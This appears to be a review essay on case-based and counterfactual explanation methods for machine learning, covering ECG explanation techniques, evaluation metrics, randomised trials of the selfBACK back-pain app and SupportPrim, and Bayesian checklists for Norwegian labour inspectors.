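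Bayrak and Bach compared PertCF with DiCE and CF-SHAP on German credit records and on the learner dataset that Verma and colleagues had used. DiCE, by Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, searches for several different counterfactuals at once, and CF-SHAP combines counterfactuals with SHAP values. PertCF did better than both on dissimilarity, the distance between the input and its counterfactual, and on instability, which measures how much the counterfactual changes when the input changes slightly. DiCE did better on sparsity because it changed fewer features. In the benchmark on the code page, PertCF has a dissimilarity of 0.05 and leaves about 80% of features unchanged.

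The sparsity is weaker because the formula changes every numerical feature with a weight above zero whenever its two values differ. A method called SHAP-C avoids this. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes how it ranks the features by their SHAP values and changes the most important ones first, until it finds a minimum set that flips the prediction.

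PertCF's lead on dissimilarity is less impressive than it looks, because the benchmark measures distance with PertCF's own SHAP-weighted similarity function, which the method also uses to find its neighbour and to decide when to stop. DiCE uses a different distance measure. CF-SHAP is also an odd comparison, because it mainly produces feature scores. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) takes its counterfactual points from ordinary nearest neighbours, which it describes as a crude method, so that the scores can be judged separately.

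### Common measures and heart signals

Such comparisons depend on how each measure is defined, and researchers use the same names for different measures. In *Evaluation of Instance-based Explanations* (2024), Bayrak and Bach surveyed the measures and introduced CEval, a toolkit that computes 14 of them. Validity is the share of counterfactuals that change the model's prediction. Redundancy counts unnecessary changes, and constraint violation is the share of counterfactuals that alter something the user has declared fixed, such as age. Sparsity even has opposite definitions. In PertCF it is the share of features left unchanged, so a high value is good, while Bayrak defines it in *CEval* as the share changed.

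In a demonstration on the CEval page, DiCE produced counterfactuals for a model that predicts people's income, and 90% of them changed the prediction. Half of them also broke a constraint, which a developer who looked only at validity would have missed.

The later work deals with signals instead of tables. *PerCE* (Bayrak and Bach, 2025) explains models that classify electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity through 12 channels called leads. It first estimates which leads and stretches of time most influence the model's prediction. It then finds a similar training recording from the target class and blends it into the patient's signal one segment at a time, most important first, until the prediction changes. By default, each altered segment is an equal mix of the two recordings.

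On 827 recordings, PerCE changed the prediction to the target class in 98% of cases, compared with 65% for the InSample baseline, and its counterfactuals stayed much closer to the original signals. Anchoring each result to a real recording does not guarantee that it lies within the data distribution, although the developers state that it does. A half-and-half mix of two people's heartbeats may look like nothing a heart would produce, especially if the beats do not line up.

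Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues, including Bach, address the alignment directly in *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025, revised January 2026). They grouped similar recordings within each of five diagnostic classes and kept the most central one in each group as a prototype, which gave 27 prototypes from real patients. To explain a new ECG, the program picks the closest prototype of the target class and stretches or compresses it to line up its heartbeats with the patient's. It then copies the parts that differ most into the patient's ECG, adding more until the model's decision changes.

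The team compared three versions on 963 test recordings:

| Version | Counterfactuals that reach the target class | Share of the signal changed | Stability under small time shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prototype | 100% | 98% | 0.53 |
| Selected parts | 100% | 80% | 0.51 |
| Aligned, selected parts | 81% | 78% | 0.76 |

The perfect score for whole prototypes is unsurprising, because the team kept only recordings that the model had classified correctly. Alignment made the counterfactuals more stable but made almost a fifth of them invalid. With alignment, 98.9% of counterfactuals involving heart attacks were valid, but only 13.2% of those involving hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle, were. This may be partly because only 23 of the 845 hypertrophy recordings had passed the filter for prototypes. Changing 78% of the signal is also hard to call sparse, when the aim was to direct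 a cardiologist to a few decisive segments.

The group has also continued to work with twin systems. In *Explainable Sleep-Wake Recognition Using a Twin XCBR System with Prototypes*, Sylvester, Bach and Kallestad (2025) use one to distinguish sleep from waking, with prototypes to make retrieval more efficient.

### Faithfulness, causes and user tests

A similar case may not show why a model made its decision. Suppose a bank's model declines an applicant because of her postcode. A twin might return another declined applicant with a similar income and age, and the first applicant would reasonably conclude that her income was too low. SHAP weights are meant to prevent this by giving more weight in the twin to the features that affect the model's decisions. But the twin averages these weights over a class, so a feature that decided one application can get little weight if it rarely affects others.

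The weights can also be unreliable. *Signal or noise?* (2026) reports a test of 12 attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a decision, on 873,710 ECGs. The scores varied between versions of a model and depended only partly on what the model had learned. The paper recommends caution with attribution methods and suggests that interpretable models or counterfactuals may serve doctors better. This favours Bayrak and Bach's work on counterfactuals but raises doubts about systems that take their similarity weights from attributions.

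PertCF and PerCE have a clear advantage here because they run each candidate through the model. If the model approves the applicant at an income of 2,375, then that income would have reversed the decision, even if the weights that led to this candidate were poor. But it is only one of many changes that could have reversed the decision, and it may not be the easiest one for the applicant to make.

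A statement can be true of the model but false of the world. Suppose that a model predicts a better recovery for back pain patients who walk more. Raising the number of steps would change its prediction, but these patients may walk more because their backs already hurt less. Bayrak and Bach blur this distinction in *When to Explain?*, where they describe a counterfactual as giving a "causal situation" and offer the example of an applicant who would get the loan if he were younger than 59. Age may well cause the model's decision, but that does not make it a cause of missed repayments, and the applicant cannot change it anyway. To predict what would happen in the world, a method needs a model of how the variables affect one another. The thesis *Causal Post-hoc Explainable AI* describes this approach. PertCF has no such model and treats each feature as if it could change independently of the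 others.

Gates, Leake and Wilkerson found that few researchers had studied whether case-based explanations help people. Mozolewski and colleagues cite a review that shows a similar gap in cardiology. Of the 213 XAI studies it covered, 43% did not validate their explanations and only 11% involved clinical experts. Bayrak and Bach tested the approach in *When to Explain?* and the twin without users, and named a user study of the twin as future work.

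Bayrak later took part in such a study with researchers in Madrid, though Bach was not an author. *An Empirical Analysis of User Preferences Regarding XAI Metrics* (Darias, Bayrak and colleagues, 2024) compared people's preferences with how explanations scored on the usual measures. Sparsity was among the measures that predicted satisfaction well, at least for the task in the study. According to Bayrak, novices preferred explanations based on examples, while experts preferred those based on features. If this pattern holds elsewhere, explanations based on cases may suit patients better than they suit doctors.

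The ECG team interviewed three cardiology experts, who rated the charts and overlaid signals for readability, clarity and amount of information. The team reports favourable responses on all three. Such ratings are useful for improving a display, but they cannot show whether it would help a cardiologist notice when the model is wrong.

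## Tests with patients, clinicians and labour inspectors

Doctors find no specific cause for most low back pain. Guidelines advise these patients to stay active, exercise and learn about their condition, but many struggle to keep this up on their own. *A Decision Support System to Enhance Self-Management of Low Back Pain* (Mork and Bach, 2018) describes selfBACK, a smartphone app that uses CBR to give each patient a new plan every week. Two randomised trials have since compared the app with ordinary care, so the evidence covers patients' health as well as case retrieval.

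### How selfBACK builds a plan

Before using the app, a patient answers an online questionnaire about her work, pain, disability, sleep, mood, other illnesses and fear of movement. A wristband then counts her steps, and once a week she uses the app to report her symptoms and whether she followed the plan. These data form a case with a patient description but no plan yet.

The system compares this description with past patients in three parallel searches. One uses the features that matter for physical activity and suggests activity goals, another suggests exercises, and the third suggests educational sessions. The 44-year-old from the invented clinic might therefore get her step goal from one former patient and her advice about sleep from another. The system then adjusts the plan using adaptation rules and her own goals. Nobody can judge a plan on the day it is proposed, so the new case can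 wait in a temporary store until her later answers show whether the plan helped. The system then decides whether to retain the case.

CBR supplies only part of what the patient receives. The trial protocol, *An App-Delivered Self-Management Program for People With Low Back Pain* (Sandal, Stochkendahl and colleagues, 2019), describes an app with a bank of 56 strength and flexibility exercises. By default, the app recommends three, with one or two from set muscle groups and the rest chosen at random. If the patient reports a flare-up, it recommends pain-relief exercises instead. It also sends encouraging messages, awards badges and offers mindfulness recordings. Any of these could help a patient even if the system had found a poor match.

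### The selfBACK trials

*A digital decision support system (selfBACK) for improved self-management* (Sandal, Øverås and colleagues, 2020) reports a pilot in which 51 people used the app for six weeks. Their average score on the Roland-Morris questionnaire, which measures disability by counting how many of 24 everyday limitations a person reports, improved by 1.8 points. This is weak evidence for the app because the pilot had no comparison group and back pain often eases anyway. In the later main trial, patients without the app improved by 3.0 points in three months.

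*Effectiveness of App-Delivered, Tailored Self-management Support for Adults* (Sandal, Bach and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of that trial. The researchers recruited 461 adults in Denmark and Norway who had recently seen a clinician about low back pain and scored at least 6 on the questionnaire. They randomly assigned 232 people to the app plus usual care and 229 to usual care alone. The primary outcome was disability after three months.

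In *Effect of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Self-Management App on Musculoskeletal Health in Patients*, Marcuzzi, Nordstoga and colleagues (2023) tested a version of the app that was also adapted for neck pain. The 294 participants were waiting for specialist care at St Olav's Hospital in Trondheim. All of them received usual care; 99 also got the app, and 98 also got e-Help, a website with self-management advice. The primary outcome was the score on the Musculoskeletal Health Questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 56, where higher scores mean better health.

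The table shows the adjusted differences after three months. The 95% confidence interval gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well.

| Comparison | Outcome | Difference | 95% confidence interval | Difference the trial was designed to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App vs usual care, 2021 | Disability (lower is better) | −0.79 | −1.51 to −0.06 | 2 points |
| App vs usual care, 2023 | Musculoskeletal health (higher is better) | +0.62 | −1.66 to +2.90 | 4 points |
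| App vs e-Help, 2023 | Musculoskeletal health (higher is better) | +1.08 | −1.24 to +3.41 | 4 points |

In the 2021 trial, the app group did better, and the difference was still there after nine months. But researchers usually put the smallest change that matters to a patient at 2 to 4 points, and even the favourable end of the confidence interval is below 2 points. Sandal and colleagues therefore call the benefit small and its clinical significance uncertain.

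In the app group, 52% improved by at least 4 points, compared with 39% of the control group. The researchers estimated that about seven people would need to use the app for one more to improve that much, with a confidence interval of 4 to 24. These figures make the app look more useful than the average does, although both describe the same data. A small average gain can lift many people over a threshold if their scores were already close to it.

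Some of the gain may have causes other than the app's advice. Participants knew which group they were in, which can influence how people rate their own disability. Only the app group wore the wristband during the trial, and counting steps may lead people to walk more, whatever plan they follow.

The 2023 trial found no significant difference on its primary outcome, and both confidence intervals exclude the 4-point benefit it was designed to detect. The setting may partly explain why the result was weaker than in 2021. In 2021, clinicians referred their own patients to the trial, and research assistants helped participants install the app. In 2023, participants got a link by text message, and 29 of the 99 people in the app group never opened the app. Marcuzzi and colleagues also analysed only those who had used it, but this did not reveal a benefit either.

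### What the trials can show about CBR

Comparing the app with usual care tests all its parts together, so if patients improve, the cause could be the retrieved cases, the exercise videos, the reminders or the wristband. Even if patients do not improve, the retrieved plans may still have been better than plans chosen another way.

The e-Help group makes the 2023 trial a closer test of CBR. Its website offered the same exercises as the app and similar educational messages, goal-setting advice and mindfulness recordings, but showed everyone the same content. The app selected from this material for each patient and changed the selection every week. The app also differed from the website in its step counts, badges and notifications, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing similar cases.

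After six months, the app group did better than the e-Help group on some secondary outcomes. Its disability score was 1.64 points lower, and its members were more confident that they could cope with pain. The average disability scores were 7.9 with the app, 8.2 with usual care alone and 9.7 with e-Help. The gap is weaker evidence for tailoring because it arose mostly from the e-Help group doing worse than people who had received no digital support. Only 59% of participants answered the main questionnaire at six months, and the researchers compared many outcomes, so the difference may be due to chance or to who dropped out.

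A direct test of the similarity measure would give all patients the same app. Patients in one group would get plans drawn from the successful patients most similar to them, and patients in the other would get plans drawn from successful patients picked at random. If both groups improved equally, the similarity measure would not be improving patients' health, however well it ranked cases.

The work on self-management continues with SmaRTWork, a randomised trial for people in Norway who are on sick leave with musculoskeletal disorders. *Effectiveness of an artificial intelligence-based self-management intervention to support sick-listed individuals* (Aasdahl, Bach and colleagues, August 2026) describes the trial's rationale and protocol but reports no results. Ottersen, who worked with Bach on detecting when similarity weights go out of date, is a co-author.

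### SupportPrim: showing past patients to clinicians

SupportPrim shows past patients to physiotherapists who treat muscle and joint pain and to the patients sitting beside them. Neither selfBACK trial report lists such a view among the app's features. Granviken, Vasseljen and colleagues (2024) built SupportPrim's case base from 105 patients of 22 Norwegian physiotherapists, as they report in *Decision Support for Managing Common Musculoskeletal Pain Disorders*. The system runs on myCBR and compares patients on 29 features, most of which help to predict recovery.

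The team tried equal weights and the data-driven weights of Jaiswal and Bach, but chose weights set by experts. Mental distress got the highest weight because it affects how well treatment works. The team based the local similarity measures on the smallest differences that matter to patients, where these were known. For example, two pain ratings within 2 points count as identical. In other measures, similarity depends on where the values fall on the scale. Exercising five days a week counts as identical to exercising six or seven, but no exercise and one day have a similarity of only 0.4.

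To check retrieval, Granviken and colleagues searched for the closest match to each of the 105 patients and compared each pair on two standard questionnaires. The pairs differed by an average of 9.3 points on the Örebro questionnaire, which predicts long-term disability on a scale from 0 to 100, and by 5.6 on the Musculoskeletal Health Questionnaire. Judging by the spread of the scores, two patients picked at random would differ by roughly 18 and 10 points, so the system finds similar patients. With 486 patients in the case base, the differences fell slightly, to 8.2 and 5.4.

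This is a modest test. The team acknowledges that the 29 features partly overlap with the questions on both questionnaires, so patients who match closely on the features should also give fairly similar answers. The 5.6-point difference is also larger than the 4-point change that the 2023 selfBACK trial counted as an improvement. Most importantly, the test compares patients' problems but doesn't show whether the same treatment works for both patients, which CBR depends on.

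SupportPrim makes this assumption harder to test because it shows only similar patients who had a successful outcome, some of whom would have recovered with any treatment. Suppose eight of ten similar patients improved with strength exercises, but eight of ten also improved with advice alone. A physiotherapist who sees three successes with strength exercises would get the impression that the exercises made the difference. To correct that impression, the system would also have to show how often each treatment failed.

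### How physiotherapists used the cases

For *Acceptance and use of a clinical decision support system in musculoskeletal pain* (2023), Granviken, Meisingset and colleagues interviewed four physiotherapists and 12 of their patients who had tried a prototype. One screen summarises the patient's questionnaire answers in red, yellow and green. Another shows the three patients with successful outcomes who are most similar to the current patient, with their treatments and their progress over three months. The physiotherapist and patient are meant to choose one of the three together and adapt that person's treatment.

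Both groups liked the summary. Patients felt that the physiotherapist had prepared for them, and the colours made it easier to raise difficult subjects. Opinions on the similar patients were more divided. Some people could not understand the radar plot comparing the patients, and the treatment descriptions were sometimes too long, too short or unsuitable. One patient found it reassuring that someone else had recovered with the same treatment, but she also wondered about her health because her best match was 20 to 30 years older.

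The physiotherapists mainly used the cases to support treatments they had already chosen. Some picked a match before the appointment, and a few patients never saw the screen. This matters for the claim that past cases make a system transparent, because a clinician who can choose among three cases can pick the one that supports her view and ignore the others. The case then justifies her decision without having influenced it. Four physiotherapists are too few to show how common this is, and two of the three interviewers had helped develop the system and train its users. But the interviews show that people can find a system acceptable overall while making little use of its cases.

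The team then ran a cluster-randomised trial comparing SupportPrim plus usual care with usual care alone. *Personalised decision support in the management of patients with musculoskeletal pain* (Granviken, Meisingset and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which assigned all of a physiotherapist's patients to the same treatment. It involved 44 physiotherapists from 33 practices, according to *Decision support in the management of musculoskeletal disorders*, an interview study with some of the participants. SupportPrim's recommendations came from the 105 cases, according to Physician's Weekly.

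The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Optimizing management of musculoskeletal pain disorders in primary physiotherapy care*, predicts that patients in the SupportPrim group would notice more improvement and function better. Any difference between the groups would be hard to attribute to the cases, because the physiotherapists also received the coloured summary, which was the more popular part in the interviews. PEDro, a database that rates physiotherapy trials, gives the study 5 out of 10 because nobody was blind to the treatment, the allocation was not concealed and follow-up was inadequate.

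A separate SupportPrim trial involves general practitioners. Its protocol, *SupportPrim* (Lervik, Vasseljen and colleagues, 2023), describes a system that supports stratified care, in which doctors sort patients into groups and offer each group matched treatments. The trial again compares the system with usual care, according to its registration (ISRCTN, *Personalized treatment for patients with musculoskeletal disorders in general practice*). Because stratified care works with groups, a benefit would not necessarily be evidence that learning from individual past patients helps.

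None of these selfBACK or SupportPrim trials compared two systems that gave the same advice with different explanations, so they cannot show whether seeing a similar case helps anyone understand, accept or question a recommendation. The two selfBACK trial reports name pain, disability, coping and quality of life as outcomes, but not trust. Rasmussen, Svendsen and colleagues (2020), in *App-Delivered Self-Management Intervention Trial selfBACK for People With Low Back Pain*, planned to measure app use and satisfaction alongside the first trial, but neither measures trust. Granviken and colleagues expect clinicians to trust SupportPrim more readily because CBR is easy to understand and includes expert knowledge. After the interviews, the team concluded that physiotherapists would need extensive training to build that trust.

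### Checklists for labour inspectors

The Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority checks workplaces with lists of yes/no questions, each tied to a regulation. Inspectors choose from a limited number of fixed lists for different industries, so a list may miss the most likely problems at a particular firm. In *Bayesian Feature Construction for Case-Based Reasoning*, Flogard, Mengshoel and Bach (2021) call improving these lists the checklist construction problem. A program has to select, from N possible questions, the K most likely to reveal a violation at a given organisation. Eirik Lund Flogard worked at both NTNU and the authority.

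The data come from 59,989 inspections between 2012 and 2019, with 1,967 different questions and just over a million recorded answers. Each answer becomes a case that contains the organisation's industry and location, the question and whether the inspector found a violation. The program then estimates how likely the question is to reveal a violation:

estimate = (v + 1) / (n + 6)

Here n is the number of times inspectors asked the question in similar organisations, and v is the number of violations they found. The added numbers represent a prior belief that about one answer in six reveals a violation. This prior is the Bayesian part of the method, and it prevents strong conclusions from a few answers.

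One question is whether everyone on a construction site has a health and safety card. In one industry subgroup, inspectors had asked it three times and found one violation, a raw rate of 33%, but the formula gives 2/9, or 22%. In one municipality, they had found 89 violations in 275 answers, and the estimate of 32% is almost the same as the raw rate. The program calculates the industry and municipality estimates separately because very few past answers match an organisation on both.

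Both estimates become features of the case, along with the number of violations behind each. To build a checklist, the program describes the target organisation, sets both estimates to 100% and uses myCBR to find the most similar cases with different questions. In the example, this search returns the question about safety cards. Without the target estimates, it returns a question that fits the organisation perfectly but has only a 7% chance of revealing a violation.

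Of the 28 points of weight in the similarity score, 13 go to the organisation's industry and location, 13 to the two estimates and 2 to the violation counts. A high score may therefore mean that a past organisation closely resembles the new one, or that the question often reveals violations elsewhere. Bar charts like those of Bach and Mork would show an inspector which of these explains the score.

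Flogard and colleagues report that their method built more trustworthy checklists than any baseline they tested. One of their measures is a justification score, the share of a checklist's questions that inspectors have already asked in organisations with the same industry and location. Inspectors may find it useful to know that a question has a precedent, but the score does not measure whether they trust the list. A sensible question also lowers the score if nobody has yet asked it in that industry and location.

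Old records contain answers only to the questions that inspectors chose to ask, so they cannot fully show how many violations a new selection of questions would find. Inspectors have to try the new lists in real workplaces. Flogard, Mengshoel, Ole Magnus Theisen and Bach did this in a 2023 field study with labour inspections, which NTNU lists under a title that describes the checklists as explainable. Comparing the new lists with the old fixed ones can show whether the whole method finds more violations. Measuring what the retrieved cases contribute would also require giving some inspectors lists that rank questions by the Bayesian estimates alone.
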